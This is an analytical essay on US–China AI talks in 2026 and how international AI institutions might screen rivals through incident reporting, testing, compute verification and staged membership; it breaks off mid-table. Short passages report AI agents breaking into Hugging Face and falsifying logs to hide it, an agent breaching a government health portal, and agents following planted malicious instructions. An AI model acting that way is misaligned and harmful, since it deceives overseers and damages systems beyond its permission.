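Former American officials defended the talks as a way to give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, as Chow reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). This argument for inclusion mostly concerns what China can do, not what it intends. China also has a reason to send delegates who disclose little, since no government wants to show a rival its vulnerabilities.

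On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng and trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan's New York headquarters. Bessent proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bessent said it was very important to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal.

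It accepted a channel within the week, but the two governments published different accounts of what they had agreed.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence", a term it said both leaders had agreed to use | "Artificial intelligence" |
| Purpose of the dialogue | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
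| Next round | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI-related incidents" |

The Chinese wording comes from Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). According to Mint, when reporters asked about the name, China's foreign ministry said that it "respects the US side's wording", but it did not adopt the term. The difference matters little in itself, since neither name would bind anyone, but it shows that one government's account of what the other accepted can be unreliable, even just after both have signed off on a summit.

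The two governments' disagreement about the purpose of dialogue may matter more. Kratsios wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control", as Stan reports. Xi has called for a global framework. Washington therefore wants a bilateral arrangement that goes no further, while Beijing can present the same arrangement as a step towards common rules. Neither government hides this difference, so each has at least learned that the other wants something different from the dialogue.

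China's commerce ministry described the New York meeting as the "first dialogue" on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Diplomats and security officials had run the discussion in Geneva. Economic officials have more regular contact with one another, which Keohane would count as an advantage. But China also wants tariff cuts from the same American officials, so those officials cannot easily tell whether China attends the AI talks out of concern about AI or to protect its trade.

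### Talking about AI while tightening chip controls

Greer said that the September talks excluded export controls on AI chips and the equipment used to make them. Stanciuc notes that Beijing had pressed to reopen those controls more consistently than it had pressed for anything else. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department announced rules to stop Chinese companies from getting round the controls by renting advanced American chips in data centres abroad.

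China threatened countermeasures the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Yet Xi went to the airport to welcome Trump, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. In its account of their meeting, China called for coordination on AI safety and did not mention the chip rules.

China continued the AI talks after Washington had excluded chip controls from them and then tightened the rules, which mildly suggests that it did not want the talks only as a way to loosen those controls. Beijing had already shown that it would walk out of talks in protest when it suspended arms-control talks in July 2024. But China also wanted to host a successful summit and keep a trade truce, and breaking off the AI talks might have endangered both. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told The Straits Times that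 the silence on chips reflected Beijing's emphasis on the broader direction of relations.

Chinese commentators saw the American position as contradictory. A week before the summit, the state-run China Daily complained in an editorial, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), that Washington advocated cooperation on AI while restricting high-tech exports to China. After the summit, He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, said that the United States needed to take concrete steps to address the friction it had introduced, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

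Bessent considered an agreement to keep humans in charge of military operations unrelated to the AI competition with China. He said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

The new rules do not clarify American motives, since they suit both a government that wants only to slow China down and one that wants mutual limits but distrusts Beijing. China would learn more from an American limit on American companies. Trump told Fox News after the summit that he was open to "reasonable" rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value", as Frudd reported in *Bessent* (2026). A Chinese official could conclude that Trump would accept rules only if they did not interfere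 with the race.

### What did the leaders agree in Shenzhen?

Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting goes further than the Lima statement because it covers all military decisions made with AI, not only the use of nuclear weapons.

The evidence for this broader promise is thinner. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement after the talks included it. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned only human control in general, not limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Two months earlier, the White House had said that Xi had agreed to a name for the technology that his own government did not then use, so Bessent's account alone is weak evidence that China made a military promise.

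Even if both leaders promised to keep humans in charge of military AI, the promise could mean very little. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander would have to confirm each strike or could approve a whole operation in advance. If one advance approval is enough, an army could leave thousands of later decisions to machines without breaking the promise. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance.

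Both armies have reasons to want this freedom. On 30 September the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. Liao agreed with the principle the two leaders had endorsed, because commanders under pressure could otherwise rely on a machine's recommendations. An exploitative state could also endorse the principle without changing its behaviour.

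Suppose an American official at first thinks China is equally likely to be cooperative or exploitative, and judges that a cooperative China was 1.1 times as likely as an exploitative one to take each of the six steps in the first table. If the steps were independent evidence, together they would raise the official's confidence that China is cooperative to 64 per cent. But all six may have followed from a single decision by Beijing to keep relations with Washington calm. In that case the official should count them once, which gives 52 per cent. A Chinese official judging the United States faces the same problem, and also has to account for a different president being in office for the first two steps.

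### The November round and the G20

The Chinese and American governments had confirmed 27 November for their next AI dialogue, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on the Taiwanese news site UDN. It is unclear from public reports whether the meeting took place. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary published three days before that date in the Chinese business publication Caixin, Gilad Abiri proposed that the two governments discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

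Discussing that subject would reveal more than a general exchange about risks, because each government would have to describe rules it imposes on its own companies, and the other could check many of them against published law. Bessent had also said he expected an exchange on how to test advanced models before release. Unlike a list of shared worries, testing rules can burden the companies that must follow them.

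Trump and Xi expect to meet again on 14 and 15 December, at the summit of the Group of 20 large economies (G20) near Miami. Trade will probably take up much of their time, since they must still complete tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports from each country, and their trade truce ends on 10 January 2027. *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), a German investors' page that relays a report in the South China Morning Post, also lists AI regulation and Taiwan as topics. The AI talks have no such deadline. Extending the truce would preserve the setting for them but would not show what either leader wants from them.

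Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing offered a better test when he told The Straits Times that frequent summits become valuable if they build enough institutional capacity that presidents do not have to intervene in every dispute. There is no evidence yet that the dialogue can operate without Trump and Xi.

### What could the incident channel reveal?

The White House has not defined an incident. It is also not public who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The Straits Times reports that the two sides agreed only "in principle to explore" a mechanism, which is less than either government claimed in September.

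Experts interviewed by VOA suggested what might count. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, gave the example of an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished research accidents from deliberate attacks. The distinction matters because a government that ordered an attack would report it as an accident or not at all.

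A clear definition of a serious incident would also make a failure to report one more informative. Suppose officials think a rival government is equally likely to be cooperative or exploitative, and that under a clear definition a cooperative government would report 80 per cent of serious incidents and an exploitative one 40 per cent. If officials then discover an unreported incident, the chance that the rival is cooperative falls to 25 per cent. Under a vague definition, a cooperative government might report only half of such incidents because it sincerely thought the others did not qualify. If an exploitative one still reported 40 per cent, the same discovery would lower the chance only to 45 per cent.

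Triolo said that both governments would first need to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents to them, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Until they have such requirements, either government could be silent because its companies had told it nothing.

Washington may face the first real test, because the best-known incidents so far involve American systems. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built on the American company OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to conceal it. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If an American agent breached a Chinese hospital's systems, Beijing could learn something from whether Washington warned it before the news broke.

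Washington may find it harder to judge Beijing in the same way. American companies, researchers and journalists have disclosed a good deal about American accidents, while the Chinese government controls the press and can keep a domestic accident quiet. American officials would often not know whether China had concealed an accident or had none to report.

The two countries' military hotline shows another way the channel could fail. Beijing suspended it in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The two governments agreed to revive the hotline in November 2023, but rarely used it.

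American officials tend to regard such refusals as reckless because they want a line of communication that is most reliable when relations are worst. The Chinese defence ministry said in 2023 that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. On this view, communication is part of a good relationship, and simply resuming it would excuse the behaviour that did the damage. A government with this view might leave an AI warning unanswered during a crisis over Taiwan even if it had no plan to exploit anyone.

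American and Chinese defence officials held the first meeting of a working group on crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026, after their governments had agreed to finish a memorandum on it. If China kept the AI channel open through the next dispute over Taiwan, that would be better evidence of its aims than its agreement to open the channel, because it would be giving up a form of protest it has used before, cutting off talks.

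### Bletchley, where China had a seat

British prime minister Rishi Sunak invited China to the first AI Safety Summit, which he hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. His predecessor, Liz Truss, urged him to withdraw the invitation because Beijing saw AI as a means of state control. Sunak replied that there could be no serious strategy for AI without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers.

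China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, to the Bletchley Park summit. It joined 27 other countries and the European Union in signing the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Wu told the summit that all countries had equal rights to develop and use AI. Two weeks earlier, Xi had presented a Global AI Governance Initiative that opposed exclusive groups and attempts to obstruct other countries' AI development.

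The declaration was weak evidence of a government's intentions, since any government could sign it without changing a law. But by signing, China acknowledged in writing the same kind of danger that worried Britain and the United States, and others could quote that acknowledgment later, as they could quote what the Soviet Union signed at Helsinki. A Chinese expert also joined the advisory panel of an international report on AI safety that the summit commissioned.

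On the second day, a smaller group of governments and AI companies agreed to cooperate on testing models before and after release, and China took no part. Britain therefore included China in a statement of principle but excluded it from the more sensitive work. Because nobody offered China a place in the testing group on stated terms, its absence does not show whether it would have accepted them.

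Later summits showed that a signature proves little. In Seoul in May 2024, China attended the ministers' meeting but did not sign their statement, which went further than Bletchley in discussing thresholds for severe risks. It may have disliked the contents, or resented its exclusion from a leaders' session the day before. A Chinese company, Zhipu AI, did sign a set of voluntary safety commitments in Seoul, which included a promise to publish a framework for managing severe risks by the next summit. In March 2025, METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, found twelve companies with such policies. Zhipu was not among them, but neither was the French company Mistral, which had also signed.

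The positions reversed at the Paris summit in February 2025, when China signed the final statement and the United States and Britain refused. Judging intentions by signatures would mean concluding that China had become more cooperative than Britain within nine months.

### The network that left China out

In November 2024 the United States hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. Its members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. AI safety institutes are government bodies that study and test advanced models, and the network was meant to help them develop common methods.

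The case for leaving China out was that the work is sensitive. Testing whether a model helps people make a biological weapon requires knowing which kinds of help matter, and that knowledge could itself be dangerous. Test results can also show attackers how to get past a model's safeguards. The case for including China was that common methods are less useful if one of the two countries with the strongest AI industries does not share them. Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, said before the meeting that all countries ought to be able to agree on preventing AI from helping bioterrorists. China also had no obvious counterpart to invite. In February 2025 a group of Chinese universities and research institutes presented the China AI Safety and Development Association in Paris as China's equivalent of the foreign institutes.

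In the members' first joint exercise, institutes from the United States, Britain and Singapore tested the same open model from the American company Meta and found that small differences in method could change the results. A later exercise covered ten languages, including Mandarin Chinese. The members did not set out to learn about one another's intentions, because most were allies that already trusted each other.

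The network's commitments were shallow even though it kept China out. It agreed on no limits to the development of AI, and the United States, its most powerful member, soon changed its own aims. Trump took office two months after the San Francisco meeting. In June 2025 his administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and said that others had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The network later dropped "safety" from its own name. Downs and his colleagues' model of dilution assumes that founders know which states are most committed, but the network's least reliable commitment came from the United States, which hosted its founding meeting.

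The network's members could still study China from outside. In September 2025 the renamed American institute published tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it could run without China's cooperation because anyone can download the models. It reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, twelve times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted to mislead them. Chinese researchers cannot examine the leading American models in the same way, because their developers keep them closed and restrict access from China.

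These tests measured how secure the models were, but could not show whether DeepSeek had neglected security because of haste, a lack of resources or something else. Beijing also had reason to distrust the tests, because the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as proof of American superiority and warned against relying on foreign AI. A Chinese official could see this as a repeat of the hormone-treated beef dispute, with a safety finding that also served one country's industry.

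### China's proposal for its own organisation

Chinese premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, three days after Trump published a plan for American dominance in AI. Li warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Chinese officials suggested Shanghai for the headquarters and emphasised help for developing countries.

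One Western view is that China wanted a body whose rules it could shape, and customers for its companies among governments that could not afford American systems. The Chinese view is that most countries had no place in the institutes' network and little say over a technology that would affect them, so someone had to include them. Both can be true, since the United States has also founded institutions out of both generosity and self-interest.

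The proposal reveals little about China's intentions because China would gain from leading a large organisation whether its aims were cooperative or exploitative. The organisation would reveal more if its rules required China to disclose something, for example by letting foreign experts test Chinese models under conditions that Beijing did not control. An organisation that mainly distributed training and equipment would show only whether China keeps its promises of aid.

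American conduct in wider forums is no easier to interpret. In 2024 the United States and China co-sponsored each other's AI resolutions in the United Nations General Assembly, neither of which required them to do anything. In February 2026 the United States voted against the members of a new UN scientific panel on AI, whom the assembly approved by 117 votes to 2. Washington may have objected to giving the UN any authority over AI, the position Kratsios took on global governance later that year. But Beijing could reasonably suspect that Washington objected to any rule it did not write itself.

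### What unofficial experts disclosed

Experts had been meeting unofficially for several years before the Geneva talks. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University began a dialogue on AI and security in 2019. Two of its leaders, the retired American general John Allen and the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying, published a joint essay in 2020 that encouraged both countries to discuss limits on AI-enabled weapons. In 2023, according to the Financial Times, staff from the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met Chinese experts privately in Geneva, with the knowledge of the American, British and Chinese governments.

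The most detailed statements came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together prominent Chinese and Western scientists. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao agreed on red lines for AI. They said no system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help design weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks autonomously, or deceive its creators. In Shanghai in July 2025, the group warned that some systems had already shown signs of undermining human control.

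Westerners learned from these meetings that some of China's leading scientists feared the same dangers as their Western colleagues. This mattered because a common objection to an agreement was that China did not take such risks seriously. They learned less about the government, because Beijing can restrict which experts travel and speak, and a scientist can be sincere while the state plans something else, as the Soviet doctors' visit showed.

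Better evidence comes from documents that the Chinese leadership wrote mainly for its own officials, who can damage their careers by ignoring them. In July 2024, four months after the Beijing meeting, the Communist Party's Central Committee, in a decision on economic reform, called for a system to supervise AI safety. Xi told the party's leadership in April 2025 that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities. But "safety" in Chinese official usage also covers security and social stability, so the documents don't show whether the leadership fears losing control of AI or of what people read.

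Yao may have access to China's leaders that most scientists lack. Xi wrote to him in June 2024 to praise his work as a teacher and researcher. But the letter is much weaker evidence of influence than the monitoring stations that Velikhov helped American seismologists set up near a Soviet test site. The Chinese equivalent would be to invite foreign researchers to test an unreleased Chinese model, and American laboratories have not invited Chinese researchers to test theirs either.

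## Can an AI institution learn a rival's intentions before trusting it?

Two governments that both want limits on AI might still refuse to let each other's researchers test unreleased models, because researchers who check that a system is safe could also learn how to copy it. An institution's members learn more about a newcomer if they ask it to reveal more, but they also drive away more of the cooperative states they want.

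### Why honest states refuse inspectors

Arms races are expensive, so two rivals should both prefer an agreement that preserves the balance of power and saves money. Such agreements are rare, and the usual explanation is that each side fears secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, find this explanation incomplete, because a state can show that it is complying by allowing inspections. If inspectors could go anywhere at any time, they would catch cheating at once, and neither government would need to know the other's intentions.

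However, inspectors also see things unrelated to the agreement. In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might arm in secret and another monitors it. The monitoring must be close enough to make cheating too risky, but it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather use what it has learned than keep the agreement. If no level of monitoring meets both conditions, the states make no deal, even though both would gain from one.

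A hypothetical example illustrates the conflict. Suppose a state gains 6 by cheating undetected and loses 4 if caught, so it will comply if the chance of detection is at least 60 per cent. The agreement is worth 5 to the inspecting state. Closer inspection also uncovers more secrets, worth 5 at a 50 per cent chance of detection and 10 at 100 per cent. Above 50 per cent, the inspecting state gains more by exploiting the secrets than by keeping the agreement, so no chance of detection gives both states reason to comply. If better procedures cut the value of the secrets by 40 per cent, any chance between 60 and 83 per cent does.

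Coe and Vaynman's first case is Iraq between the 1991 Gulf War and the American invasion of 2003. Iraq obstructed inspectors mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that both hid his weapons programmes and handled his personal security. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact people plotting a coup. In recordings captured later, Saddam and his officials discuss this danger. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had banned weapons, but it had none and had suspended its programmes by 1996.

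The officials were closer to the truth about Saddam's intentions, since he planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended. But his obstruction was poor evidence of that plan. A ruler with no such plan who faced the same threat of a coup would also have kept inspectors out of his palaces.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft or armies. Spies and newspapers could follow the construction of a battleship for years, so the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Factories that made civilian aircraft could switch quickly to military ones, so limits on air forces would have required inspections. Britain refused inspections, partly because they would have revealed how few weapons it had. France was counting on British help against Germany and would then have had reason to doubt that help. A government whose AI laboratories were far behind, or poorly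 protected against theft, might also refuse inspection to hide such a weakness.

In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites at any time, then concluded that it could not accept such inspections itself. The 1987 missile treaty became possible partly because American negotiators devised a sensor for the exit of a single factory. It showed whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. Soviet leaders had meanwhile decided that their generals' secrecy mostly hid waste and incompetence, and Gorbachev had come to think that inspection would give less away. His acceptance of inspectors is therefore weaker evidence that his aims had changed.

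The three arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but their size doesn't show how often fear of exposure decides the outcome. Much of the evidence also comes from officials' own accounts of their reasons, and officials with something to hide cite security too. AI companies could likewise use trade secrets as an excuse.

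Fear of espionage also makes a state's answer much less informative. If it led only four in ten cooperative states to accept inspectors, rather than the nine in ten in the earlier example, while three in ten exploitative states still accepted, acceptance would raise the chance that a rival is cooperative from 50 to only 57 per cent, and refusal would lower it to only 46 per cent.

### Can inspectors check AI without learning its secrets?

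Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, doubt that an AI institution can learn a rival's intentions before trusting it. They compared 24 military technologies by how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses and by how widely armies and industries use the technology. Nuclear plants can serve either purpose, so inspectors have to go inside, but states could accept this because the plants are isolated and inspections reveal little about the rest of a country's forces. Warships are part of a much larger industry, but outsiders can recognise them without going inside.

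Technologies with both problems are in what Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone". Their main example is anti-satellite weapons. In talks that began in the late 1970s, the Soviet Union wanted a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans struggled to find a way to prove it was not a weapon. Inspecting satellites closely enough to verify a ban would have exposed other military secrets, and the talks failed. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be in the dead zone too, because a military system may look like a civilian one until someone examines its code, and the same code may be used across the economy. They suggest rules about what states do with AI instead of what they possess. States could then detect harmful acts, but only after the damage is done.

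The computing power used to train the most advanced models is one part of AI that is hard to hide. Training them takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. In this respect, a large training run is easier to control than the software it produces.

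*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, describes six ways to check such large-scale computing while protecting secrets. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that record data such as electricity use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. Secure computers could analyse the technical records and report only whether a laboratory had done what it declared, much as the sensor did at the missile factory.

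Many of the technical methods do not exist yet or are untested against a determined cheat. Governments could use the other three sooner, but those depend on how loyal the cheats' colleagues are and how well they lie. The disagreement with Vaynman and Volpe is therefore partly about whether engineers can make such devices work, and partly about scope, because Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for months. A small program that guides a drone would remain in the dead zone.

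### AI advances faster than governments learn

METR, the American testing organisation, measures AI progress by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model can complete. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that this length doubles about every 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, which is about sevenfold growth in a year. METR considers its measurements unreliable for the longest tasks, so the current pace is uncertain, but annual meetings like those of the American and Soviet navies would clearly be too slow.

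The delay matters most for starting small. In the earlier two-round example, each side thought the other only 20 per cent likely to be cooperative, and the first round revealed intentions only if its stakes were between 40 and 67 per cent of the second's. Suppose the stakes of an AI agreement also double every 4.2 months. If the second round came a year after the first, the first round's stakes would be only about 14 per cent of the second's. An exploitative state would then behave well in the first round and wait for the second. For the first round to reveal intentions, the two would have to be about two and a half to five and a half months apart. Stakes may grow much more slowly than task length, which would leave more time, but nobody has measured them.

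Meeting more often isn't enough to learn a rival's intentions. A government's partners learn little more from twelve monthly reports than from one if the government decided at the start to make them all look honest, and they learn little about a new model from testing its predecessor.

Progress in AI methods also makes cheating easier to hide. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would allow more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, only in monitored facilities. They cite a 2024 estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. To keep the same control, the limit would have to fall from 16 chips to about 5 after one year and to less than one after three. A single advance can also match nearly two years of progress at that rate, as the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, did when it cut the computing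 needed about sevenfold. The treaty would therefore restrict research as well as training. Inspectors would then need to know what scientists were working on, which brings back the problem of secrecy.

### Four possible prices of admission

Four entry requirements come up repeatedly in discussions of AI agreements.

The lightest obligation is to report incidents. A cooperative state that reports them risks embarrassment and may show attackers where its systems are weak. An exploitative state bears much the same burden, because it can report minor accidents and conceal the serious ones. Outsiders can check a report only when an incident crosses a border, since the victim then has its own records. Members would therefore learn the most by requiring reports of cross-border incidents, such as an AI agent breaking into a foreign computer. Paul Triolo, a consultant VOA interviewed about the planned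 US–China channel, said that how long such a channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

Joint testing before release burdens a cooperative state more, because its companies lose time and foreign testers may find weaknesses or collect the model's answers to train a copy. Under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, an international body would run the tests in its own or monitored facilities, and governments would normally see only a summary. An exploitative state could submit a harmless model and keep a more dangerous one for its army. Testers could confirm that a company had released the model they examined, but they would learn nothing about a model the state never submitted.

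Disclosing large computing clusters is a better test because a false declaration is risky. Data centres are visible to satellites and use a great deal of electricity, and chip makers have sales records. A state that omitted a cluster might be caught, as North Korea was when it declared too little plutonium. But even a cooperative China would have a reason to refuse, because a full list would show Washington which chips had reached China despite American export controls and help it close the remaining routes. China might accept if the United States promised not to use the list that way, but it would have to trust that promise.

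Allowing inspectors into data centres and laboratories is the most demanding requirement. Inspections could expose a cooperative state's methods or the files that contain a finished model, and would expose an exploitative state's hidden projects as well. Sealed devices that both sides had examined would reduce the cooperative state's losses without reducing the exploitative state's much.

The next table uses the hardest case from the earlier worked example, in which membership is worth 10 to a cooperative state and 14 to an exploitative one that can take know-how. The burdens are invented.

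| Price of admission | Burden on cooperative state | Burden on exploitative state | Who joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | 1 | 2 | Both |
| Joint testing | 3 | 4 | Both |
| Disclosure of clusters | 3 | 9 | Both |
| All three together | 7 | 15 | Cooperative state only |
| Inspectors with full access | 11 | 20 | Neither |
| Inspectors limited to sealed devices | 4 | 15 | Cooperative state only |

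On these numbers, the three requirements together keep out the exploitative state, although each reveals nothing on its own. Cluster disclosure provides most of the deterrent, but only because a lie would probably be discovered. If the exploitative state could easily hide its clusters and the burden of disclosure fell from 9 to 3, it would join and gain 5.

Only the sealed devices are enough on their own to tell the two states apart, and engineers have not yet shown that the devices work. Until they do, members would have to combine lighter requirements and spend money checking that they are met.

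### Whom would published proposals admit?

Since 2023, proposals for AI institutions have differed over membership largely because they address different dangers. In May 2023 the leaders of OpenAI suggested an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect any AI project above a certain size. Such an authority would have to include every country with a project that large, whatever the country's intentions, because any project it missed might be dangerous.

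*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposed an organisation that would certify whole countries if their laws on civilian AI met an agreed standard. Members could refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries and stop selling those countries chips. This is close to the rational-design idea of a demanding entry requirement, with a benefit that members can withhold. The requirement is largely about domestic law, which outsiders can read, though they may find it harder to see whether a government enforces it. The standard does not cover military AI, so a state could qualify and still race to build weapons. Amodei's proposed coalition would also use chips to attract members, but would begin with democracies.

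Another 2023 proposal, *Multinational AGI Consortium* by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, would have member states develop advanced AI together in one secure organisation and forbid it elsewhere. This could end the race between members, but it would also make mistakenly admitting an exploitative state much more harmful, because its scientists would work on the world's most advanced systems and could take what they learned home.

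Scher and colleagues would give the central role to the two main rivals, the United States and China, as the first members of a governing council. Other states would join for security guarantees and access to AI computing, or because of sanctions if these incentives failed. The United States and China would begin without trusting each other, so each would run its own checks and have access to everything the treaty's inspectors found. Scher and colleagues think leaders would agree if they understood that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at every mental task, could kill everyone. A government convinced of this would gain nothing by cheating, even if it were ruthless in every other way. Its rivals would therefore need to learn how dangerous it thinks AI is, but leaders can exaggerate their fear as easily as their goodwill.

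Under their draft, a sudden inspection of a suspected site needs the council's unanimous approval, so either of the council's first two members could block an inspection of itself just when its rival most needs an answer. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the draft is partly based, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote against it. A veto would still be informative, but the other side could easily misread it, as the Iraqi case shows.

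China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization would admit any state that wants to join. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026), a draft written mostly at Tsinghua University, compares the entry conditions of fifteen AI agreements and bodies. Those that require shared values, such as the Council of Europe's AI convention, emphasise rights and safety, while China's proposal combines open membership with an emphasis on development and national sovereignty. Guey and colleagues call this combination distinctive, but they judged it from a founding statement, which can promise more than a negotiated treaty. In June 2026 the proposed organisation had a name, a host city and a purpose, but no agreement on who would fund it or make its decisions.

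Neither condition of entry reveals whether a state would honour a limit on AI. Open admission doesn't distinguish between states, because every type can join. A test of values checks whether a country is a democracy, but democracies also break agreements and dictatorships sometimes keep them. A better argument for preferring democracies is that, as Coe and Vaynman point out, open societies are easier to monitor from outside because their newspapers, companies and courts disclose so much. Members could therefore admit a democracy with fewer inspections, even if they were no surer of its intentions.

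Another option is to do without foreign members. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) raises the possibility that strong chip controls and protection against theft could preserve the American lead. Washington could then limit advanced AI through its own laws, at least for a while, without worrying about what China wanted. But Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. That would leave Washington time for little more than a few rounds of testing.

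### Letting a rival in by degrees

Inclusion and screening are easier to combine if a newcomer joins in steps, because members can then learn from its conduct before they give it a vote or their most sensitive knowledge.

Observer status is the simplest such step. An observer attends meetings but cannot block decisions, so admitting one does not weaken the members' commitments. However, an observer reveals little more about its aims than a guest at a summit does. Members can ask observers to file the same reports as everyone else and can limit how long they remain observers. The World Trade Organization expects most observer governments to start negotiating for membership within five years, but an AI institution would need a much shorter limit. The network of AI safety institutes could have made China an observer in its exercise on testing models in several languages, because Chinese researchers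 had something to contribute and there was little for them to steal.

Members can also widen a newcomer's access as its record improves, provided they begin with benefits they can take back. They cannot take back know-how. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research, and India kept what it had learned when Canada ended its nuclear cooperation. Members can, however, cut off computing power that a newcomer rents in their data centres. The newcomer would keep any models it had already trained, so members would also need to limit what it could train.

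A third design gives every member light duties and a smaller core heavier ones. A state whose intentions are in doubt can join the outer group without weakening the core's rules. The core usually consists of states that trust one another, but that doesn't suit AI, because neither the United States nor China would be likely to accept strict limits that the other escaped. The two rivals would have to form the core together, as Scher and colleagues propose, and accept inspections that most members do not face.

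Tiers can also outlast the reasons for them. Koremenos and colleagues note that Japan and Germany have been unable to reverse the 1944–45 decision to deny them permanent seats on the UN Security Council. A country with little AI industry today might be a leading developer in five years. The rules should therefore specify in advance which conduct moves a state up or down, because members of a privileged core will not want to negotiate those terms later.

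### A path from first contact to full membership

Scher and colleagues also sketch a gradual route to their treaty, which they present as one possible scenario, not a recommendation. The two presidents would first promise not to be the first to use AI to attack targets such as power grids and hospitals. Their governments would then exchange confidential lists of their most important systems and give notice of large training runs. They would test ways to verify limits before adopting any limits, and other countries would join along the way. Scher and colleagues do not specify what conduct would justify moving from one stage to the next.

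Suppose an American government starts out 30 per cent sure that China is cooperative. The table lists six steps that both countries take in order. As in the earlier model, a cooperative state gains 2 from cooperating if its partner complies, and 1 from cheating a partner that complies. The table shows how much the state would lose at each step if its partner cheated, which determines how confident it needs to be before taking that step. The last column shows how much more likely a cooperative state is than an exploitative one to complete the step honestly. All the numbers are illustrative.

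| Step | Loss if cheated | Confidence needed | Confidence on reaching the step | How much likelier a cooperative state is to comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Alerts about serious AI accidents | 0.1 | 9% | 30% | 1.1 times |
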